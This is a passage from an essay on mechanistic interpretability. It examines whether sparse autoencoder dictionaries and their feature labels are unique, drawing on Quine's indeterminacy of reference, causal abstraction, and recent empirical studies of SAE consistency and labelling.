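A tenth feature for strongly red, faint squares would fix the second row but not a ratio of five to one. Each feature used alone covers a single ray from the origin, and no finite number of rays covers a region of the plane. So the combined dictionary fails as soon as colour and shape vary independently. In the first case, all the red squares lie on one line, which is exactly what the richness condition forbids. (The theorem also requires every pair of features to occur together, including red with blue, but the argument about rays does not need this.)

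Where both dictionaries are exact, the data leave open whether the model has one vehicle for red squares or two that it combines.

### Testing the theory of atomic features

Nobody knows M for a real model, and any trained SAE is probably too small to hold all the model's atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle. A dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers the most frequent atoms if its error is close to the lowest possible for its size. This result holds only if the sparsity is right and no atom always accompanies another in the data, since nothing could separate two atoms that always occurred together.

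The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that square root is 64. Simulations recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

The principle leads to two predictions that could have failed. Features in a small SAE should mostly reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two directions as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7.

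About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of the five larger SAEs (72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other). Comparing firing patterns instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15%.

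These results count against the view that every SAE divides the activations in its own arbitrary way, but they are weaker evidence that the activations are built from atoms. Frequent patterns in text might dominate the training of any SAE, whether or not activations are exact sums of a few directions. The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, and principal components are a weak baseline because they depend heavily on the data. Peng and colleagues propose repeating the tests inside language models.

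### Parents and children

Real concepts break the assumption that no feature always accompanies another. Every labrador is a dog, so a "dog" feature should be active whenever a "labrador" feature is. In such cases the directions are not unique, even if the description is exact and sparse. For a parent with direction a₁ and a child with direction a₂,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

for any number λ. The extra parent strength on the right makes up for what the new child direction takes away.

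Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "labrador" be (0, 1), and take λ = 0.5. The new direction for "labrador" is (−0.5, 1).

| Input | Original strengths | New strengths | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a labrador | dog 3, labrador 2 | dog 4, labrador 2 | (3, 2) |
| a poodle | dog 3, labrador 0 | dog 3, labrador 0 | (3, 0) |
| a teapot | dog 0, labrador 0 | dog 0, labrador 0 | (0, 0) |

Both dictionaries are exact, and the same features are active on every input. Only the strength of "dog" on labradors has changed. Sparsity gives no reason to prefer either dictionary, because "labrador" is never active alone. If it were, with the vector (0, 2), the new dictionary would need two features where the old one needed one, so the old one would be sparser.

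Two SAEs can therefore have a low match rate even when their features are active on the same inputs. The old and new directions for "labrador" have a similarity of 0.89 at λ = 0.5, 0.71 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = 2. If we matched features by direction with a cutoff of 0.7, we would conclude at λ = 2 that the second dictionary had lost the labrador feature, although the feature is active on exactly the same inputs in both dictionaries. Someone who labelled the features from those inputs would probably choose the same labels for both. The two dictionaries would differ under intervention, because adding the direction (−0.5, 1) reduces "dog" as it increases "labrador".

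A negative λ can give absorption. Suppose both strengths on a labrador are 2, and let λ = −1. The strength of "dog" becomes 0, and the "labrador" direction becomes (1, 1), which represents both features. The "dog" feature no longer fires on labradors, so the SAE uses one fewer active feature. Peng and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a child's strength can exceed its parent's, since the parent's new strength would then have to be negative on some inputs. With that and other assumptions, they prove that a large enough SAE recovers both parents' and children's firing patterns, though not their directions.

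They also predict that if a parent feature splits as SAEs grow, it should return as the SAEs grow further. In one series, a feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of the test words starting with "ab" in the SAE with 512 features, but on only 24% in the SAE with 2,048, because "ab" had its own feature there. In the largest SAE, it was active on 95%. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, so at least in this case, the splitting seems to have come from an overly strict sparsity setting.

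*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches the opposite conclusion for dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of active features instead of counting them. In an optimal dictionary of that kind, no feature is active only when another is, so it cannot contain both a parent and its child, at any width, unless their directions coincide. A test of about 3,700 features from a GPT-2 SAE found no pair that violated the paper's conditions. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest dictionary for one of the embedding models. The models and criteria differ, so the counts are not directly comparable.

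The proofs are consistent because they concern different objectives. In the coloured shapes example, 2 red + 2 square has an L1 penalty of 4, while the equivalent 2.83 units of a single "red square" feature have a penalty of 2.83. Similarly, giving 3 red + 1 square its own direction reduces the penalty from 4 to 3.16. If the dictionary has enough room, adding another combined feature therefore always lowers the L1 penalty, until every ray in the data has its own feature. Whether the ideal dictionary has a feature for dogs thus depends on whether the objective counts features or adds up their strengths.

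### Exact sparsity and low error

A TopK SAE uses exactly k features by design, but that does not show that the model does. The theorems apply only if activations really are sums of a few directions, and the most direct sign of this would be an SAE with very little error. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and feature strengths if their error is low enough, their features occur in varied enough combinations, and directions that are active together are distinct enough. The last condition can be measured, because it only has to hold for combinations that occur in the data. The largest possible difference between the SAEs shrinks to zero as their error does.

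On Pythia-160M activation vectors rescaled to length 1, a TopK SAE with 4,096 features left a mean squared error of 0.166, well above zero. Dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported.

However, their firing patterns agreed much less. Nelson and colleagues matched the features and compared which ones were active on each input. The number active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.40. With 40 features active in each, that means about 23 in common. They also prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not determine the strengths. In the toy dictionary, for example, one encoder could describe (3, 4) with two features and another with the third alone. Researchers label features by their firing patterns, so this disagreement matters more for labels than the agreement between directions.

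### Concepts that are curves

The theorems also assume that each concept has its own direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. The model seems to use these arrangements, because moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed its predictions smoothly.

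A circle brings back the freedom to rotate. If the days lie on a circle around the origin, every point is

cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂

for two perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, and the same pair turned by any angle would do equally well. The points fill every direction in the plane, so no choice of axes makes them sparser.

An SAE cannot avoid the problem by adding features. With one feature active at a time, the SAE's rays never cover the whole circle. With two active at a time, it can cover the circle, but it needs at least three directions in the plane because strengths cannot be negative. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition at level 2 fails.

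Real SAEs on Llama were messier, needing considerably more features to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. To represent calendar years, many SAEs had features for the last digit, each active for one year in ten, alongside features for the decade. The researchers think some of the disagreement between seeds may arise because there are several equally valid ways to cover a curve.

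Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can also produce curves if their strengths vary together in the right way, and show that small sets of SAE features recover the arrangement of dates and colours. They may well be right, but then the same activations have two descriptions, one with a circle as its basic unit and one with several directions whose strengths are correlated. We cannot use a uniqueness theorem to choose between them if the theorem already assumes that the basic units are directions.

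### What each design assumes

Any SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identify these assumptions by working out where in that space a single feature can be active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from all others. TopK makes features compete and can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input, which assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

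Experiments with artificial data confirmed both limits. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had features that picked out one cluster perfectly, but their best score was about half the maximum for another cluster, which no straight line could separate from the rest. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single k suited all five.

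Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE that activates features according to the distance between an input and a set of learned reference points. It picked out both clusters in the first test perfectly. This SAE makes its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. The researchers do not present it as the best design for every purpose.

Two types of SAE can each be highly consistent across seeds and still find different features, because they are built on different assumptions. Consistency across seeds also doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. In Wang and colleagues' tests on artificial data, ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true dictionary.

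### Methods that aim at a unique dictionary

Several recent methods try to make SAEs satisfy the conditions of these theorems. They do very well on artificial data but less well on real models.

Nelson and colleagues allowed feature strengths to be negative, discouraged similar directions among features that are active together, and had the encoder refine its answer in several steps. On artificial data, these changes raised the similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the full method had the lowest error, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less across runs than those of ordinary TopK SAEs (0.80 against 0.81). Allowing negative strengths without the other two changes gave the best agreement there, with a similarity of 0.87 and an overlap in firing patterns of 0.63. They suspect that different training runs get stuck at different solutions.

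In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate search for each input, which finds the best sparse description it can under the current dictionary. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including some where other methods collapsed. The similarity of TopK dictionaries to the true one fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 features to 0.18 with about 12,000. On four small language and vision models, the new method reached an average similarity of 0.84 between dictionaries and a correlation of 0.78 between strengths, which are 18% and 36% higher than the average of six SAE designs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may be partly because real activations are not sparse sums of directions.

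Two other methods come with proofs. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, adjust each feature's offset during training to control how often the feature is active. They prove that their algorithm finds all the true features if the data follow their statistical model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a practical version learned more consistent features than TopK. Wang and colleagues train an SAE to put its features in a fixed order, which also removes the freedom to reorder them. On Gemma-2 2B, the order and the earliest features were more stable than in comparable SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

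Better training methods have reduced the disagreement between SAEs, so poor training clearly caused part of it. But if a method is nearly perfect on data that meet its assumptions and falls short on real activations, there is also some reason to doubt that real activations meet those assumptions. The experiments so far do not show whether the shortfall comes from violated assumptions or from the difficulty of training.

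### From the dictionary to the assumption

If activations met the conditions of Peng and colleagues, premise 1 would be hard to defend. Any rival dictionary would use more features at a time, contain more features, or fail to describe some activations exactly. But a defender of relativity could reply that the dictionary is unique only given a sparsity assumption. The best description differs depending on whether we assume an L1 penalty, a fixed number of active features, a measure of distance or a preference for curves. Reference would then be relative to the assumption instead of the dictionary.

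The strength of this reply depends on what kind of claim the assumption is. The assumption that a model builds each activation from at most K directions is a claim about the model, and it could be false. If it is true, someone who trains an SAE with a different assumption and gets different units has made a mistake, however consistent the results. In George's terms, a description can be relative to an assumption without several assumptions being equally correct. The choice between rival claims about how the model works would be a case of underdetermination, and further evidence could settle it.

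But not everything in the theorem is a claim of that sort. No language model literally satisfies the richness condition for K of 2 or more, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, and finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. A dictionary with a separate direction for every possible text would describe all of them exactly, with one active feature each. We reject such a dictionary because it would be absurdly large and many of its directions would be almost identical. Those are good reasons, but they concern how useful or simple a description is, and whether simplicity can also make a description correct is a separate question.

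Even if no assumption is privileged, the relativity argument still has no example of two dictionaries that conflict over referents. In the coloured shapes example, the labels from both dictionaries are true at the same time, just as "wolf", "grey" and "animal" can all be true of one animal. In the labrador example, both dictionaries have the same labels. When the days of the week lie on a circle, rotating the axes leaves Wednesday at the same point.

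## Labels that fit the same feature equally well

Suppose researchers have settled on a dictionary and want to label one of its features from the inputs that activate it. If two labels are coextensive (they apply to exactly the same inputs), the feature's activations give no reason to prefer either.

Quine's argument applies to features only when two labels necessarily fit the same inputs. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" meet this condition because no input can fit one without fitting the other. The labels "wolf" and "snow" for the wolf feature fit the same inputs only by accident, since a photograph of a wolf on grass would fit "wolf" but not "snow".

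Two labels can happen to fit all the same cases, even far beyond one dataset. No rabbit has ever been to the Moon, so no genuine photograph could distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit that isn't on the Moon". A short story about a rabbit on the Moon could, and researchers can run a language model on such a story.

### Four labels for a rabbit feature

Researchers could label a feature that is active on text about rabbits as "rabbit", "small furry animal", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage".

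If a label named the topic of a passage, "undetached rabbit part" would fail, because few passages about rabbits discuss undetached parts. Researchers reading their own language can't save the label by supposing that "rabbit" in the passage refers to rabbit parts, because Quine takes the words of one's own language at face value. The odd labels do better if a label names something present in the scene that the passage describes, so the table uses that reading to compare each label with the feature's (invented) activity.

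| The passage describes | The feature is | "rabbit" | "small furry animal" | "undetached rabbit part" | "rabbit stage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rabbit crossing a lawn | active | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| a hamster asleep in its cage | silent | fits | fails | fits | fits |
| a hairless rabbit the size of a dog | active | fits | fails | fits | fits |
| a dried rabbit's foot on a keyring | silent | fits | fits | fits | fits |
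| a rabbit's ear showing above long grass | active | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| a rabbit in the headlights for a split second | active | fits | fits | fits | fits |

The hamster rules out "small furry animal". The keyring would rule out plain "rabbit part", which is why Quine specified that the parts are undetached. "Rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" all fit the last two passages, because the ear belongs to a whole rabbit in the grass and the rabbit in the headlights has a life before and after that moment. If the feature had been inactive on even one of these passages, all three labels would have been wrong.

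An automatic scorer might still give these three labels different scores. A language model given the label "undetached rabbit part" would probably predict that the feature is active on passages about anatomy, and the label would score badly because the model misinterpreted an odd English phrase. A scorer that applied the three labels correctly would make the same predictions with each.

### Wolves and snow

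Demichelis's example of inscrutable reference, the image classifier that confused wolves with snow, is a case of accidental coextension. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer of Google's Inception network, using 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

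Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find out whether people would notice the flaw, so they showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of the pictures had most affected the predictions, only three students trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

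So the original experiment already included photographs that separate "wolf" from "snow". The 20 training photographs didn't separate them because the researchers had deliberately left out the evidence that would. Demichelis also lists candidates for what "gavagai" designates, such as the rabbit's whiskers, its entire head and the animal in a specific position. More evidence can separate these too, because the linguist can wait until the rabbit turns its back or moves.

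More photographs might rule out "snow" too. "Light background at the bottom" fits the classifier's answers equally well, and a photograph of a wolf on pale sand would help distinguish the two labels. Early layers of image models mostly respond to simple visual patterns, so the second label is probably more accurate.

### Labels that further inputs can refute

Researchers studying language models ran into accidental coextension before they had SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, by collecting the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and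 briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have had a plausible label for the neuron.

Many neurons showed more than one pattern, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets, but both also found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions.

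Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Merging the datasets would often have hidden the problem. When the researchers compared two datasets, the neuron's ten strongest activations in one were usually all stronger than any in the other, so the top ten from the merged data would have shown only one of the patterns.

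Looking at the strongest examples also doesn't reveal where a feature unexpectedly fails to activate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 passages that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, without showing it any label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. Most of the roughly 2,000 features they tested, from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

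To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Features in larger dictionaries therefore seem more likely to have labels that are too broad, although the test left out rare features and those that need a long context.

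If the imagined rabbit feature did not activate on half of all new passages about rabbits, "rabbit" would be too broad a label, and "pet rabbit" might fit better. But "undetached part of a pet rabbit" and "stage of a pet rabbit" would fit just as well, so a more precise label would still have rivals that necessarily apply to the same passages.

One label can also fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed expert-written labels for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about seven features. The expert's notes record some differences that the labels omit, such as that one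 "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in multiple languages.

McCann proposes a score that would reward more specific labels. For each feature, researchers find the other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. They collect texts on which either the original feature or one of these similar features is active, but not both, and test whether a language model can use the label to tell which feature is active on each text. A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5. The score should expose many vague labels, but "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would get the same score if the language model applied both correctly.

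A label shared by several features can still be correct for each of them. The 101 "plural nouns" features are different vehicles, in two models and at several layers, but they could have the same content, just as two printed copies of the word "rabbit" do. McCann also suggests an easier correction, which divides a label's score by the number of features that have it. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 even if the label were exactly right for all of them.

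Labels can score well even when a network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. Scores for the random copies were relatively low in the smallest models but close to those for the trained network in the largest. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores may therefore require little more than each token having the same input vector every time.

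But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network might have a feature for the token "rabbit", and the label "rabbit" would score well on most text. However, the feature would not activate on a passage that calls rabbits "bunnies", and it would activate on one about an old television's "rabbit ears" aerial. Interpretability researchers are much more likely to confuse a word with the thing it names than to confuse rabbits with their undetached parts, and they can use ordinary text to settle whether a feature responds to the word or the thing.

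### Counting, sameness and tracking

If no input can distinguish between "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage", the way the network uses the feature might. As Williams reads him, Evans held that a predicate should apply to objects whose boundaries in space and time speakers are sensitive to. People show this sensitivity when they count rabbits, recognise one they have seen before, or follow one through a story. An Evans-style test would check whether the rabbit feature helps the network do these things.

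For counting, the three labels seem to predict different answers to "How many?":

| The text describes | Counting rabbits | Counting undetached parts | Counting stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rabbit at one moment, with its ears and tail | 1 | more than 1 | 1 |
| one rabbit at noon and again at dusk | 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| two rabbits at one moment | 2 | more than 2 | 2 |

Answers of 1, 1 and 2 suggest that the model is counting rabbits, but they don't show that this feature helped produce the answers. Researchers would also have to find where the model represents the count and check that the feature affects it. The count should rise when a second rabbit arrives and stay the same when the text mentions the first rabbit's tail.

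Testing for sameness requires pairs of stories, such as one in which the rabbit with the torn ear comes back at dusk and one in which a different rabbit with a torn ear arrives. The rabbit feature could be equally active in both, in which case it could not distinguish them on its own. The network might still distinguish them by combining the feature with other information about which rabbit is which. A test of this would introduce a lame rabbit and a healthy one, refer to them as "it" and "the other one" for several sentences, and then ask which is lame.

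*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a running count inside six open-weight models. In three of them, shifting the count by one item changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. In the other three, shifting the count did not change the answer. The study also found that the part of the activations that carried the count could carry an object's history, which is closer to tracking.

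A wrong answer would not show that a model fails to represent individual rabbits. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced a counting failure to how information moves through the network, so a model's output can differ from what it represents.

Evans's objection about the white foot suggests a test with adjectives. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that pick out the items on a list that satisfy a condition, such as being a fruit. Attention heads let one position in a text draw on information from others, and the model uses largely the same heads when the condition changes. Researchers could give such a model a list that includes a white rabbit, a white house and a brown rabbit with a white foot, and ask for the white things. They could then check whether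 the model processes "white" the same way next to "rabbit" as next to "house".

The rabbit feature might play no part in any of this, which would be a reason to think it does not work like a term and so does not refer to anything.

### Quine's likely reply

If the feature instead passes every test, Quine would probably reply that the components that count and compare need labels too. If one of them increases by one with each new rabbit, one researcher might label it "number of rabbits" and another "number of rabbits whose parts are present". A component that links the rabbit at noon to the rabbit at dusk could be labeled "is the same as" or "is a stage of the same rabbit as". Both labels in each pair fit everything the component does, just as both translations of "tolo" fitted everything the native said.

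Williams shows in detail how the reply would work for stages. If Mopsy is the only rabbit in a hutch all Tuesday, the hutch contains infinitely many rabbit stages that day. But we can count by the relation that unites the stages of a single rabbit instead of by identity. All the stages in the hutch stand in that relation to one another, so the count is one. Williams concludes that counting poses no problem for a Quinean who favours stages.

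Williams finds the case for indeterminacy strong for stages but weaker for undetached parts. Williams can handle adjectives by letting "white" apply to a part when the relevant whole is white, and context determines whether that whole is the rabbit or its ear. Fodor's example of the ear is harder to handle, because if the context can change mid-sentence, it is difficult to keep "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" from coming out true. The corresponding sentence for stages, "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", sounds acceptable.

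The same difference should appear in a network. If a model searches a list for items that are both a rabbit and an ear and selects none, the result fits the label "rabbit stage", but someone who favours "undetached rabbit part" has to reinterpret "both" as well.

Quine's reply is right that no result would refute the rival labels outright, but the tests make those labels harder to defend. Once researchers know that the feature contributes to a count, to judgements of sameness and to a search for white things, anyone who adopts a rival label must also relabel all those components. If the network also processes "white" in exactly the same way next to "rabbit" and next to "ear", a defender of the parts label has to say that the same representation has different contents in different contexts. This is possible, as with the word "now", which refers to a different time whenever someone uses it.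 But it would make the uniform processing look like a coincidence, whereas we would expect uniform processing if "white" means the same thing in both places.

Other rival labels pass all these tests without such complications. One is "set whose only member is a rabbit". Two rabbits correspond to two such sets, and the set at dusk is the same as the set at noon exactly when the rabbit is the same. Under this label, "white" counts as true of a set when its member is white. The pairing of rabbits with sets is one of Quine's proxy functions. Because it gives each rabbit its own set, a network that counts and tracks rabbits correctly also gives the right answers about the sets.

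## Whether causal tests inside the network settle the referent

Quine's linguist can only watch and question the native, while an interpretability researcher can read every weight in a network, record every activation, and change any activation partway through a computation to see what happens next. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists with this kind of access to brains, and observe that we already have it with artificial networks, limited only by our computing resources.

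The difference that counts most against applying Quine's argument to features is that researchers can look inside a network. Quine ignored the inside of the speaker's head because people learn language in public, but a feature is not a word in a public language, so his reason does not apply. Researchers can find out which earlier components activate a rabbit feature, which later components depend on it, and what the model writes when they remove it from one passage or add it to another. According to the argument from internal access, Quine's linguist lacked these facts, and together they leave only one thing that the feature could stand for.

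Quine would not have accepted that causal tests inside the network settle the referent. He held that even all the truths about nature do not determine a single correct translation, and facts about a network's internals are among those truths. There is a proof that he was right, at least about causal tests.

### Relabelling an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. They treat the algorithm H as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. A network L carries out H if there is a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

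τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose a model ends a story about a pet rabbit with "hutch" and a similar story about a hamster with "cage". If copying some of the activations from the hamster run into the rabbit run changes "hutch" to "cage", those activations seem to represent which animal the story is about.

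Suppose one algorithm has a variable whose values are "rabbit" and "hamster", and a rule that leads from "rabbit" to "hutch" and from "hamster" to "cage". A second algorithm has the values "undetached rabbit part" and "undetached hamster part", with a rule changed to match. Swapping the rabbit value for the hamster value leads both algorithms to predict "cage", and their predictions match for every other intervention too.

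Geiger and colleagues state that if a causal model's variables are redescribed through any one-to-one mapping, the new model matches the original under corresponding interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that such a redescription can be chained with other exact matches. So if one algorithm passes every causal test on a network, all its one-to-one relabellings pass as well. These relabellings work like Quine's proxy functions, except that they preserve the results of interventions rather than the truth of sentences.

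The Quinean is therefore right that no intervention inside the network can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". But the argument from internal access holds for ordinary labelling mistakes, because an intervention can show that a feature has nothing to do with what its label describes. With some qualifications, it also holds for which units a network has, since that depends on how the network's parts affect one another. The Quinean's more general claim, that no physical fact could favour "rabbit", doesn't follow from the result about relabelling, because the physical facts about a network include its training history as well as the effects of interventions inside it.

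### What a feature detects and what it does

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead obtain labels from the weights, without running the model on any text. A language model has a vector for each input token and a vector for scoring each possible output token. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the input vectors gives the tokens that tend to activate the feature. Multiplying its decoder direction by the output vectors gives the tokens that the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, these more likely tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

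Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens resembled one another in spelling and in the model's vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, an average of about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on thresholds they chose by inspection, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved them.

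In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the earliest layers picked out a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none picked out a coherent set of output tokens. After the first third of the network, almost no features picked out coherent input tokens, and by the final layer, over half picked out coherent output tokens. Gemma 2 shows no such split, as one would expect of a model that uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. So for many features in Llama, a label based on input tokens would have no counterpart based on output tokens, or vice versa.

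To check the output side, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token (the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities). The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features of matched size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. This is partly expected, because a direction that points towards a token's output vector will raise that token's score unless later layers cancel the effect, but the test does show that later layers don't usually cancel it.

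In some cases a unit's triggers and its effects suggest different labels. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, but an automated description of what activates it does not mention John. In both cases the effect explains why such different passages activate one neuron. The two kinds of label also do not apply to exactly the same passages, so researchers can discover the difference.

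Labelling by effect works less well if a feature's effect changes with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from many passages and compared the resulting changes in all the logits. They used three types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. Few features changed the logits in the same direction every time.

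Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which concern fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the context supplies. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged" and later repeats the string, and the model has to produce "enlarged" again. A feature that helps with this promotes a different word in each prompt, so no list of promoted words would describe it, although "repeat what came next last time" might. The researchers found only four or five such features per SAE for this task and between 20 and 78 for a task about made-up rules, but thousands for countries (12,900 in one SAE). The effects of the pointer-like features were mostly scattered, while those of the country features more often stayed within a few directions. Part of this contrast may come from how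 the features were selected, because the researchers chose country features by their effects under intervention and pointer-like ones by when they were active.

The effect of an intervention can also change with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that made a model perform a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each made the model perform one task but, when added together, made it perform an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these directions to behave this way, so the directions a model normally uses may be less erratic. Even so, the results show that what a model writes after researchers add a large amount of a direction is weak evidence of what that direction represents at ordinary strengths.

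### Axes that the nonlinearity singles out

A dictionary's directions can be rotated without changing the reconstruction, so reconstruction alone does not determine them. The network's computation removes much of this freedom wherever it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

ReLU turns the vector (3, −4), which holds the values of two neurons, into (3, 0). Now describe the original vector by the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its coordinates are

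- 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.4,
- −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) = −4.8.

Applying ReLU to these gives (0, 0), a different result. One can still describe the original network using the rotated axes, but only by replacing ReLU with a rule in which each new coordinate depends on both old ones. Reordering the neurons or multiplying their values by positive numbers doesn't require such a replacement, but a rotation generally does. Newer models use smoother functions than ReLU but still apply them to one neuron at a time.

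SAEs often describe the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one by one, so its axes are not special in the way that individual neurons are. However, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the stream. These vectors give a set of directions that does not depend on anyone's choice of SAE width, sparsity penalty or random seed.

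Researchers knew about the nonlinearity in 2023 and still gave up on neurons because of superposition. Whether neurons are good units is an empirical question, and the evidence published in late 2026 has mostly favoured them. Cammarata and colleagues once found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With later architectural improvements and the same training data and model size, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 7% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have two related functions instead of one main one, and that 2–4% remain unexplained.

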